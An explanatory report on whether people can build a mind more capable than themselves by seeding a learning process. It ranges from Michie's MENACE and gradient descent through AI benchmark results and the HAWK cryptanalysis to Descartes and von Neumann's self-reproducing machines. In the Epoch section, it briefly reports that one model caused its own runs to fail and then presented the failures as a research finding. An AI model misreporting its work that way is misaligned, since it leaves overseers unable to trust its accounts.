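# Whether people can build a mind more intelligent or creative than their own by starting a learning process

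## The question and the argument in outline

Whether people can build a machine more intelligent or more creative than themselves is an old question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. One side holds that a machine contains only what its makers put into it, so no machine can think better than the people behind it. The other side replies that makers can build something that learns, rather than a finished mind, and its later abilities can come from the learning. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Today's leading AI systems all come from learning processes, so the dispute now matters in practice.

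In this report, the *maker* of a system is the person, team or society that builds it. A system *surpasses* its maker if it does better than the maker at a stated task or range of tasks, by a stated measure. *Seeding* a system means specifying its starting state and how it learns, then letting the learning process produce its later abilities.

### Where the extra intelligence would come from

Most things people make lack most of their makers' powers. Puppets cannot breathe, for example, and paintings do not grow. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly raises the puzzle this poses for machines: "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?"

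The intuition that people cannot build a mind more intelligent or creative than their own has some reasoning behind it. If a programmer writes every instruction a machine follows, an observer can trace anything clever the machine does to a line of the program, and that line to the programmer. It is hard to see where anything beyond the programmer's own understanding could get in. This reasoning rests on a more general claim, the *maker principle*, that nothing can make something greater than itself.

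Kelly also lists exceptions. People have built machines that run faster and see further than they do, and a school calculator does arithmetic thousands of times better than the child using it. The calculator is not very puzzling, because its designers knew how to add and multiply, and it carries out the same steps quickly and without slips. The harder case is a task the makers cannot do well themselves. Kelly's example is chess at world-champion level, where the program must play better than any of its programmers, none of whom is a master.

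### One game, two ways to build a player

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough that a machine player can be built in either of the two ways at issue. One way is for a programmer who knows the game to write out the rules of good play. The programmer tells the machine to make the first available move on this list: complete a line of three, block the opponent's line, make a fork (two threats at once), stop the opponent from making a fork, take the centre, take a corner opposite the opponent's, take any corner, take any side. A machine that always follows these rules will not lose.

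All the skill in that machine came from its programmer. Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, an introduction to machine learning for general readers, notes that programmers must understand in detail how to do a task themselves to write such instructions. If the programmer forgets about forks, the machine will keep losing to them until someone adds the missing line.

The other way is to build a player that starts with no idea of good play and let it improve. The British researcher Donald Michie described such a player, MENACE, in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963). MENACE was a stack of matchboxes full of coloured beads, with one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face. Each colour stood for a square on the board. To get the machine's move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook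 it and tilted it, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front gave the move. The box for the empty board held four beads each for a corner, a side and the centre, so at the start each opening had one chance in three.

The operator taught the machine after each game by changing the beads in the boxes it had used. If the machine had lost, the operator removed the bead that had selected each of its moves. After a draw, the operator added one bead of the same colour to each box used. After a win, the operator added three. So if a corner opening led to a win, the first box then held seven corner beads out of fifteen, and the chance of a corner opening rose from 33 to 47 per cent. A loss would instead have lowered it to 27 per cent, with three corner beads left out of eleven. Boxes for later positions held fewer beads, down to one of each colour at the machine's fourth move, where a single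 defeat could remove a move for good. Michie wanted late moves to change fastest because they are probably more responsible for the result.

Michie then had a computer play both sides, at about a game a second. When both sides played at random, the opening player had an advantage of about two to one. When both learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games. Learning against a random opponent went less well, and neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie blamed rewards and punishments that were too strong, which entrenched some bad habits early.

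Michie supplied the positions, the legal moves, the number of beads and the scale of reward, but he never stated which moves are good. No box contained a rule about forks, though a player near expert standard has to cope with them.

The game is too small to show a machine surpassing anyone. Perfect play always ends in a draw, and Michie could have written the list of rules instead. But the maker has to know how to play well to write the list, and needs only the rules of the game and a way to tell a win from a loss to set up the matchboxes.

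### How modern learners work

Cotra describes machine learning as a search through possible programs. The search needs a space of candidates, a set of examples or games to try them on, a way of scoring them, and a method for moving from one candidate to a better one. There are usually too many candidates to try them all. If each of Michie's boxes offered only two moves, there would be 2<sup>287</sup> ways to fill in the table, a number with 87 digits. So practical methods start with one candidate, often chosen at random, and improve it in small steps.

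Matchboxes also need someone to list every position, which nobody can do for chess or for English sentences. Modern systems instead use a *neural network*, which is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The first list can hold the colours of a photograph's pixels, or one number for each square of a board. Cotra's miniature example has three inputs, two units in the middle (engineers call them "neurons" because they loosely resemble brain cells) and two outputs. Each middle unit multiplies the three inputs by three numbers of its own, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Each output does the same with the numbers it receives from the two middle units.

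The multipliers are the network's *parameters*, or weights. This network has ten; large language models have billions or even trillions. The form of the calculation stays fixed, and the network's behaviour depends on the parameters, much as MENACE's play depended on its beads.

*Training* is the step-by-step adjustment of these numbers so that the network does better on data or earns more reward. The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each parameter, the computer works out how the error would change if that parameter went up slightly, and then moves all of them a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

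$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a parameter, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the size of the step. The smallest possible case is a model with one parameter that predicts $wx$, and a single example in which $x$ is 2 and the right answer, $y$, is 6. Starting from $w = 1$, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The derivative, $2x(wx - y)$, is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the squared error 0.64. Another step moves $w$ to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The value 3 came from the example and the procedure, without anyone typing it in.

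*Training data* are the examples a model learns from. When nobody has the right answers, makers can instead use a *reward*, a score for how well things turned out, such as a won game. Researchers call training by reward *reinforcement learning*, and MENACE is an early example. In *self-play*, the learner practices against itself or a copy, as in Michie's computer version, so its opponent improves as it does and it needs no human games. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned only by self-play.

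A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers don't know how to choose good parameters in advance, so they begin with random ones. The model predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process is repeated trillions of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls this stage *pre-training*. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model is rewarded for answers that people prefer, or for mathematics and computer code that a program can check for correctness.

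### The argument in five steps

The reply to the old objection can now take the form of an argument:

1. People can start a learning process without knowing what it will learn.
2. What the process learns comes partly from data, environment, search and computation, and not only from the makers' knowledge.
3. Nothing known caps the result at the makers' level.
4. The makers cannot reliably tell in advance where the process will stop.
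5. So surpassing human intellect is a live possibility.

Premise 1 matches how people in the AI industry describe their own work. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* ordinary software, which does what a person programmed it to do, with AI systems that are "grown more than they are built". The developers choose the network's general design, the broad type of data and the training method, and the working parts form during training. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares such systems in Quanta Magazine to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works. The metaphor has limits, and Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that language models are still human artifacts, the result of research, engineering and product design. Premise 1 is compatible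 with this, because it requires only that makers can do all this work without knowing what the system will end up able to do.

Premise 2 offers an answer to Kelly's question about where the extra intelligence could come from. The matchbox machine got the information that a certain move loses from games in which that move lost. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a more ambitious example, in which an AI learns to predict each entry in the journal of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but an AI that captured them would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. The AI would get this further knowledge from the planets,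 through the data Brahe recorded.

The third premise is that nobody has found a law that prevents a learner from surpassing its maker. A proof of the maker principle would refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares see no theoretical impediment to exceeding one's teacher. AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI risk, points out that people already build bulldozers stronger than themselves and aeroplanes faster than themselves. It also sees no reason to expect humans to be near the best design for general intelligence, because they were only the first one that worked and they were produced by evolution, which cannot plan ahead.

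On premise 4, Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. The word "reliably" in the premise leaves room for forecasts, even good ones, as long as they don't establish with confidence where the learning process will stop. Turing, for example, expected a teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside a learning machine but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

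In the first four premises, the makers are the team that builds the system, but the conclusion is about human intellect in general. A chess program could beat all of its programmers and still lose to the world champion, so an argument that a system can outdo its makers needs a further step to show that it can outdo everyone else.

### What makes a possibility live

A *live possibility* is an outcome that no known principle rules out and that has enough support for people to take it into account in their decisions. The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, called a hypothesis live if it appeals as a real possibility to the person who hears it, and measured its liveness by that person's willingness to act. The same idea can therefore be live for one person and dead for another. The definition used here keeps James's link with action but is less personal, because whether a principle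 forbids a certain kind of machine does not depend on who is asking.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. A perpetual motion machine fails the first because the laws of thermodynamics forbid it. A fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row passes the first, since no law forbids it, but fails the second because it is too unlikely to plan for. How much support is enough depends on the stakes. For example, a town may sensibly build a wall against a flood with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in any given year.

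The argument is easiest to misread in the second half, because the absence of a cap is not evidence that a learner will reach the level in question. The design of Michie's computer program did not rule out faultless play, but the program did not achieve it in either run against a random opponent. Premise 4 does not provide that evidence either, because makers who cannot tell where a process will stop have no way to know that it will go far.

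Kelly also argues that people move too easily from vaguely picturing a mind greater than their own to expecting that they can make one. A frog's mind cannot invent a greater one, and in Kelly's view the human mind may lack some necessary ingredient too. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Kelly that machines can surpass people, but they also distinguish whether anything rules out such a machine from whether present designs, training methods and data are enough to build it.

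So the step to the conclusion needs positive support. Premise 2 provides some by naming possible sources of additional ability. The rest has to come from cases where learners surpassed their makers or teachers, and from reasons to think that such cases extend to harder and broader tasks. Without that support, the first four premises establish only that nobody has shown it to be impossible for people to build a mind more intelligent or creative than their own this way.

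## What it means to surpass a maker

Michie's matchbox machine, MENACE, eventually beat him. *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991) describes their first tournament, which ran to 220 games over two days. Michie won easily at first, but after 20 games MENACE was drawing consistently. He then used unsound moves to try to trap it, and these worked until the machine learned to cope with them. Michie gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

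Whether MENACE had surpassed its maker, Michie, depends on the measure. It was winning more games than he was, but he was taking risks in order to win, and a careful player never has to lose at noughts and crosses. The score therefore doesn't show that the machine could play better than Michie at his best. Any claim that a machine has surpassed its maker also depends on who counts as the maker and how many tasks are compared, and people who argue about such claims often don't specify these.

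### Who is surpassed, and at how much

A single designer is usually the easiest to surpass. A team is harder to surpass than any of its members, because they know different things. The best human specialist in a field may be even better at the task, and seldom belongs to the team. Humanity working together, with its libraries and division of labour, is the hardest to surpass.

That highest bar can also rise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, points out that people can raise their collective intelligence with better tools and better institutions, such as scientific journals and peer review. Those tools can include AI. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects people and AI together to do better than either alone until, as in chess,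 it eventually becomes more efficient to use AI alone. But if people may consult the machine they are competing with, they can always copy its answer and tie, so the comparison with humanity makes sense only if people have to do without that machine.

The range of tasks matters just as much. Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for a general intelligence that does vastly better than the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. A machine could surpass its makers in many ways without coming near this standard. It could do better overall than any one person across a wide range of tasks and still lose to a specialist at each of them, just as a decathlete may beat a champion sprinter over ten events but lose to the sprinter over 100 metres.

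### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that greater intelligence could take. One is a *speed superintelligence*, which the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's 2009 essay put the speed of an artificial neuron at up to a million times that of a biological one. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in about half a minute.

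Machines already surpass people in speed and stamina at some research tasks. In 2003 physicists began a calculation about black holes in very small model universes. They knew what they wanted to calculate, but the work was too laborious to finish. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, completed it in 2026, largely on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

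The EA Forum defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, such a system is especially good at work that divides into parts, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 such a job, designing a prototype operating system. TechRadar reports in *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* that more than 1,000 AI agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a system that boots.

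The remaining form, *quality superintelligence*, is what people usually have in mind when they doubt that a mind can make a better one. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a mind at least as fast as a human's and qualitatively much more intelligent. Such a mind can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom suggested in 2009 that these qualitative advantages might come from better architectures and learning algorithms, and that they are harder to predict than gains in speed and memory but may be more important.

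Quality may not be separate from speed. A person with enough pencils and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so in principle a person could produce whatever a machine produces, only more slowly. The words "in practice" address this. A language model with a billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications for each word it writes. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take about 300 years per word and would not have to understand any of it.

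### Beating a designer and outplaying one

At a 1952 conference on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could *outplay* its designer, which he considered harder than beating the designer. A designer who looks only a few moves ahead can build a machine that looks further and wins by brute calculation. To outplay the designer, the machine would have to win by better judgment when both look equally far ahead. Ashby thought it could, by a process of selection.

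Chess positions typically offer about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead, one by each player, means considering about 900 sequences. Looking four ahead means about 810,000, and six ahead means about 729 million. A computer that looks six ahead will find traps that a player who stops at four will miss, even if it is no better at judging positions. When both look equally far ahead, the better player is the one who better judges the positions where the calculation stops.

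In Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon accepted that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. He added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily weaken the machine. This gives the designer a kind of power over the machine, but not greater skill at chess.

Julian Bigelow, an American engineer, objected to Ashby that analysis and strategy cannot be separated. Ordinary chess advice partly supports this. The maxim that rooks belong on open files sums up what happened in many games, and a player who follows it can calculate less because other people did some of the calculation earlier. A machine that could follow every line of play to the end would need no strategy.

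A weaker form of Ashby's comparison still holds despite the objection. Even if judgment and calculation are not separate abilities, an observer can count the positions each side examines during a game and see who wins when the counts match. MENACE is an extreme case because it did not look ahead at all. Whatever skill it had was judgment in Ashby's sense, built up in its beads by earlier games. But the count leaves out the work done during learning. A machine that has worked through millions of positions in training can seem to play by pure judgment afterwards, and Bigelow could fairly reply that it did the analysis earlier.

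### Some hard cases

A pocket calculator surpasses its designers, and everyone else, at arithmetic. But the designers already knew the steps it follows, so in Ashby's terms it does not outplay them. It therefore gives little support to the idea that people can build something that thinks better than they do.

A pupil who outgrows a teacher may end up with better judgment as well as a quicker mind. But the pupil also learned from books, other people and practice, so surpassing the teacher does not mean surpassing the society that helped. Similarly, the team that trains a language model chooses the method, but a vast number of other people wrote the training text. The model can therefore contain far more knowledge than its team has, even if none of it is new to humanity.

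A chess engine plays better than the team that built it and better than the world champion. It surpasses the best human specialist, which the pupil may never do, but it does so only at chess.

A company surpasses its founder at many tasks because it combines the work of many people. No one person could design and build an airliner, for example, but a company can. Existing companies are still not collective superintelligences, because a collective superintelligence has to outperform every current cognitive system, including existing companies. A company is also not an example of something surpassing humanity, because it is itself part of humanity working together. This last objection doesn't apply to a thousand AI agents organised like a company, because their abilities do not come from human staff. Bostrom pointed out that each new copy of an artificial mind, unlike a new employee, could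 start with everything its predecessors had learned.

People now disagree most about language models that know more than any one person but fail at simple things. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and agrees that the model solves extremely hard problems, but finds it very poor at working out what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz notes that Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

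Much of this disagreement is about how to measure whether a model has surpassed its makers. A model's enormous knowledge can make up for its lapses if the measure is an average over many tasks, but not if the model has to do better than people at nearly every task.

### Machines against paid professionals

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better tests of range because it uses jobs that real clients commissioned. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI assembled 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives a total of more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 a project. For one project, the client supplied a photograph and measurements of an engagement ring and wanted a 3D model and realistic images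 of the same ring with a differently cut stone.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare it with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The later figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the last four models, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

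| AI agent or model | Score | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. When the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it allowed up to 24 hours per project and provided a computer with over 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticise each draft, which improved the results. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is still striking.

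A success on this index means a tie or a win against the person the client happened to hire, who need not be the best in the field. Speed and cost don't affect the score. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% therefore means that it at least matched the professional on about 99 jobs and fell short on about 141. But hardly anyone has the skills for all 23 fields, so a single freelancer who attempted every job would probably score much lower. Fable 5.2 probably surpasses any one person over the full set, though it usually loses to the relevant professional.

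What people find difficult did not predict where its predecessors failed. The Center found that a model's success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. The models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. They were also poor judges of such work. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to deliver a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model was malformed, which only someone who opened it would have seen.

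Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a narrower test using its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The group had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first attempt. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). This evidence comes from one small organisation, but it is consistent with the results from the freelance projects.

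### The attack on HAWK

The strongest results for machines are in narrower and more technical work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic published a much better attack on it than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

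HAWK's security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in spaces with very many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that was feasible to find. Several copies of Mythos read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and the two eventually agreed that the attack worked.

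For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a challenge, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Keys of the size proposed for real use remain impractical to attack. But the designers would have had to double the key size to regain the lost security, and efficiency was HAWK's main attraction, so they withdrew it.

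HAWK's designers did not make Claude, so the attack mainly shows how the model compares with specialists. Among its makers, the researcher who ran the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice. A companion result allows a more direct comparison between the model and the people running it. Mythos took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

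The margin over the specialists is much smaller than "60 hours against two years" suggests. The scheme was open to review for two years, but that is not the number of hours people spent trying to break it. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Daan van Gent, who had worked on such an attack, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. Ducas thinks that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step, and that people were already exploring the ideas behind the attack.

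The cryptographer Matthew Green reached a similar verdict in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Green wrote that the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics and came from applying well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before. That makes it look like beating rather than outplaying. But part of that thoroughness was persisting with an idea that another copy of the model had dismissed, and it is hard to say whether this was diligence or good judgment. Bigelow's objection applies to research at least as well as it does to chess.

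### Which senses are settled

Machines can surpass their designers and the best human specialists at single tasks, as they did long ago in arithmetic and chess. They can also surpass people at some kinds of research and programming by working faster and in greater numbers. They have even surpassed humanity as a whole on particular problems, in the sense of finding the answer first. Anthropic mentions two open mathematical conjectures that AI models resolved in 2026, the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures.

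No machine yet outperforms the relevant specialists at nearly everything, as results from the freelance projects and Epoch's office tasks both indicate. The shortfall may not be permanent, given the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. It is also unclear whether machines can surpass humanity's joint efforts across all of science, which would take much more than outperforming people on particular problems.

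People disagree most about whether machines can surpass their makers in quality of thought. Anthropic describes Claude's cryptographic research as on par with that of top experts. Green sees no sign of a ceiling on the models' progress but thinks it is a mistake to consider them superintelligent, and compares working with them to wading in a pond whose floor suddenly drops away. Better scores alone may not settle the dispute, because a machine can earn them through labour, judgment or some mixture that nobody knows how to separate. Machines already beat their makers at chess, so anyone who still holds that people cannot make something greater than themselves must mean "greater" in one of the senses still in dispute.

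## The principle that nothing can make something greater than itself

The maker principle sounds like common sense, but it is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. A product has only what its maker gives it.
2. A maker cannot give more than it has.
3. So no product exceeds its maker.

Both premises are true of money. Someone with five pounds cannot give away ten, and someone whose only money was a gift has no more than they were given. The premises hold less well for abilities. A running coach who has never broken four minutes for the mile can train an athlete who does, because much of the athlete's speed comes from their own heart, lungs and years of practice.

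Saying that one mind "exceeds" another also requires a scale for comparing them. According to The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, Kelly has objected to talk of superhuman AI by arguing that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. If Kelly is right, the maker principle is meaningless too, because it relies on the same ranking of minds. Both sides can avoid the problem by naming a task and a way to measure performance on it.

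### Descartes and the total cause

René Descartes relies on a similar principle in the Third Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2004). He takes it as obvious that an effect can have no more reality than its total cause. He asks where the effect could get its reality if not from the cause, and how the cause could give reality it didn't have. These two questions correspond to the two premises above.

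According to Descartes, only something that contains everything in a stone, "either straightforwardly or in some higher form", can produce the stone. Similarly, something that heats a cold object must be at least as perfect as heat, though it need not be hot. God, for instance, is not hot but can heat things because God contains heat in a higher form.

Descartes needed the principle to prove that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, and he thought that a finite person could not be the source of an idea with so much in it, so it must have come from an infinite being. He thought he could have produced his ideas of stones and other bodies himself.

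Descartes recognizes only a few broad degrees of reality. A quality, such as a shape, has less reality than the thing that has it, and a finite thing has less than an infinite God. A person and a cleverer machine are both finite things, so the machine need not rank higher on this scale. A follower of Descartes could answer that he includes supreme intelligence in his definition of God, so intelligence is a perfection and a more intelligent thing has more reality.

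Even on that reading, the principle applies to the *total* cause, which is everything that went into producing the effect. The total cause of MENACE's skill includes Michie, but also the rules of noughts and crosses, its opponents' moves and the results of its games. The total cause of a language model includes its engineers, but also the people who wrote its training text and the events they wrote about. Descartes's principle implies that the model cannot exceed all of these combined, but does not rule out the model exceeding its engineers alone.

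Anyone who uses the principle against machines has to choose what "cause" means. The principle is false if the cause is the human maker alone, because pupils sometimes surpass their teachers. It may be true if the cause includes everything that contributes to the result, but then it doesn't limit the human maker.

A defender could object that the rest of the cause, such as a pile of game records, is not intelligent, so adding it to the engineers adds no intelligence. This assumes that a combination can never have more of a quality than its best part has, which is false of temperature. A cold match struck on a cold box bursts into flame. The chemicals in the match head already contained the energy, but neither the match nor the box was hot. Energy is conserved but temperature is not, and nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence.

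Descartes could say that the match contained the flame "in some higher form". But if the phrase is loose enough to cover a cold match, it also covers a learning program, a computer and a pile of game records, so the principle rules out very little.

### The argument from design

The argument from design runs in the opposite direction, from the product to the maker. The English clergyman William Paley gave its best-known version in 1802. Someone who finds a watch on a heath will see that its parts work together for a purpose and conclude that it had a maker. Living things have parts that work together even more intricately, so Paley concluded that they had an intelligent maker too.

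Paley also imagined a watch that could produce other watches. He argued that the finder should admire the original watchmaker even more, and should not credit the parent watch with designing the watches it makes. People who credit a learning machine's best moves to its programmers reason in much the same way.

But the design argument shows at most that a watch had a maker capable of making it, not that makers are always greater than their products. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already raised this difficulty in a 1779 book. A person who admires a fine ship may imagine that its carpenter was a genius, and then discover a dull workman who copied others. The ship is so good because shipbuilders had made trials, mistakes and corrections over many generations, and the carpenter did not have to understand all of that process.

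### Von Neumann's version

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann made the puzzle more precise. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of that machine, along with equipment to read the description and do the building. It should therefore be more complicated than anything it builds, just as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it produces. Von Neumann called this a "degenerating tendency". If it held without exception, each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before.

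Living things do not behave this way. They have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become much more complicated. Von Neumann added in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), lectures that Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death, that the early organisms were too simple to have contained any description of the later ones. Each conclusion seemed obvious to him when he thought about the right examples, but the two contradict each other.

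He used "complication" to mean a thing's ability to do difficult and involved things, which is close to what people mean when they wonder whether a machine could outdo its maker. He admitted that the concept was vague, and he counted parts when he needed a number. Measures such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, came later.

### A machine that builds its equal

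Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join parts, cut them apart or handle signals. A chain of girders can carry a description, or any other message, in binary code. A link with a side piece attached stands for 1, and a link without one stands for 0.

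He borrowed his main idea from Turing, who had shown that a single computing machine can do the work of any other, even one twice its size, if it has a description of the other machine. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would use descriptions to build things. It has three components:

- **A, the constructor**, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
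- **B, the copier**, turns one description into two identical ones, without interpreting it.
- **C, the controller**, makes B copy the description and then makes A build from one of the copies. It attaches the other copy to the new machine and sets the pair free.

If $\phi(X)$ is the description of a machine $X$, the process is:

$$(A+B+C) + \phi(X) \;\longrightarrow\; (A+B+C) \;\text{ and }\; X + \phi(X)$$

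So far $X$ can be any machine. The decisive step is to give the machine a description of itself, so that $X$ is $A+B+C$:

$$(A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C) \;\longrightarrow\; (A+B+C) \;\text{ and }\; (A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C)$$

The new machine now has everything its parent started with, including the description, so it can reproduce too. The parent is left without a description unless B makes an extra copy.

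Von Neumann's machine carries a description of A, B and C, which it uses in two ways. A follows the description as instructions, and B copies it. Because B can copy the description without instructions about what it contains, the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever. Rocha (2024), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, notes that cells also use DNA in both ways, translating it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann proposed the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

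### From an equal to something greater

This machine builds another as complicated as itself, so complication no longer has to decrease from maker to product, though it does not yet increase. The constructor can build things larger than itself, but von Neumann pointed out that it needs correspondingly larger instructions to do so, and the extra complication comes from those instructions.

He then added another device, D, which can be anything. If $A+B+C$ receives a description of $A+B+C+D$, its offspring will have a working device that the parent lacked. If $A+B+C$ has a million parts and D has 100,000, the offspring's machinery is 10 per cent larger than the parent's. But someone had to write the description of D that the parent carried, so a defender of the maker principle can still credit that person with the improvement.

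Random changes to the description can produce improvements that nobody thought of first. A change to the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. A change to the part that describes D will give the offspring an altered device, which it will pass on to its own offspring. As Rocha stresses, a change to D itself is not passed on, because offspring inherit only the description. Most accidental changes will do nothing useful, but now and then one may improve D or add to it.

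The constructor can stay the same while what it builds becomes more complex. The physicist Freeman Dyson considered this the main lesson of von Neumann's work, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines. More complex organisms can evolve through changes and additions to the genetic instructions, without any redesign of the machinery that reads them.

### The critical size

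Von Neumann concluded that the maker principle holds only for simple machines. A machine with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only things simpler than itself, but machines with more parts can build others more complicated than themselves, and the growth can become "explosive". He guessed that the critical number was in the millions if the parts were simple, but said he had no good estimate.

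The number depends heavily on what counts as a part. Von Neumann later designed a self-reproducing machine on a grid of squares, each with 29 possible states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares. This figure does not refute his guess of millions, because a square with 29 states is a different kind of part from a girder.

Von Neumann's theory also had gaps. He ignored fuel and repairs, and did not explain how the first such machine could arise. Computers of his time could not run the grid design, and the first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995. He thought it was a separate question whether machines could progress from simpler, less efficient types to more complicated, more efficient ones, and that nobody could answer it properly without defining efficiency more clearly.

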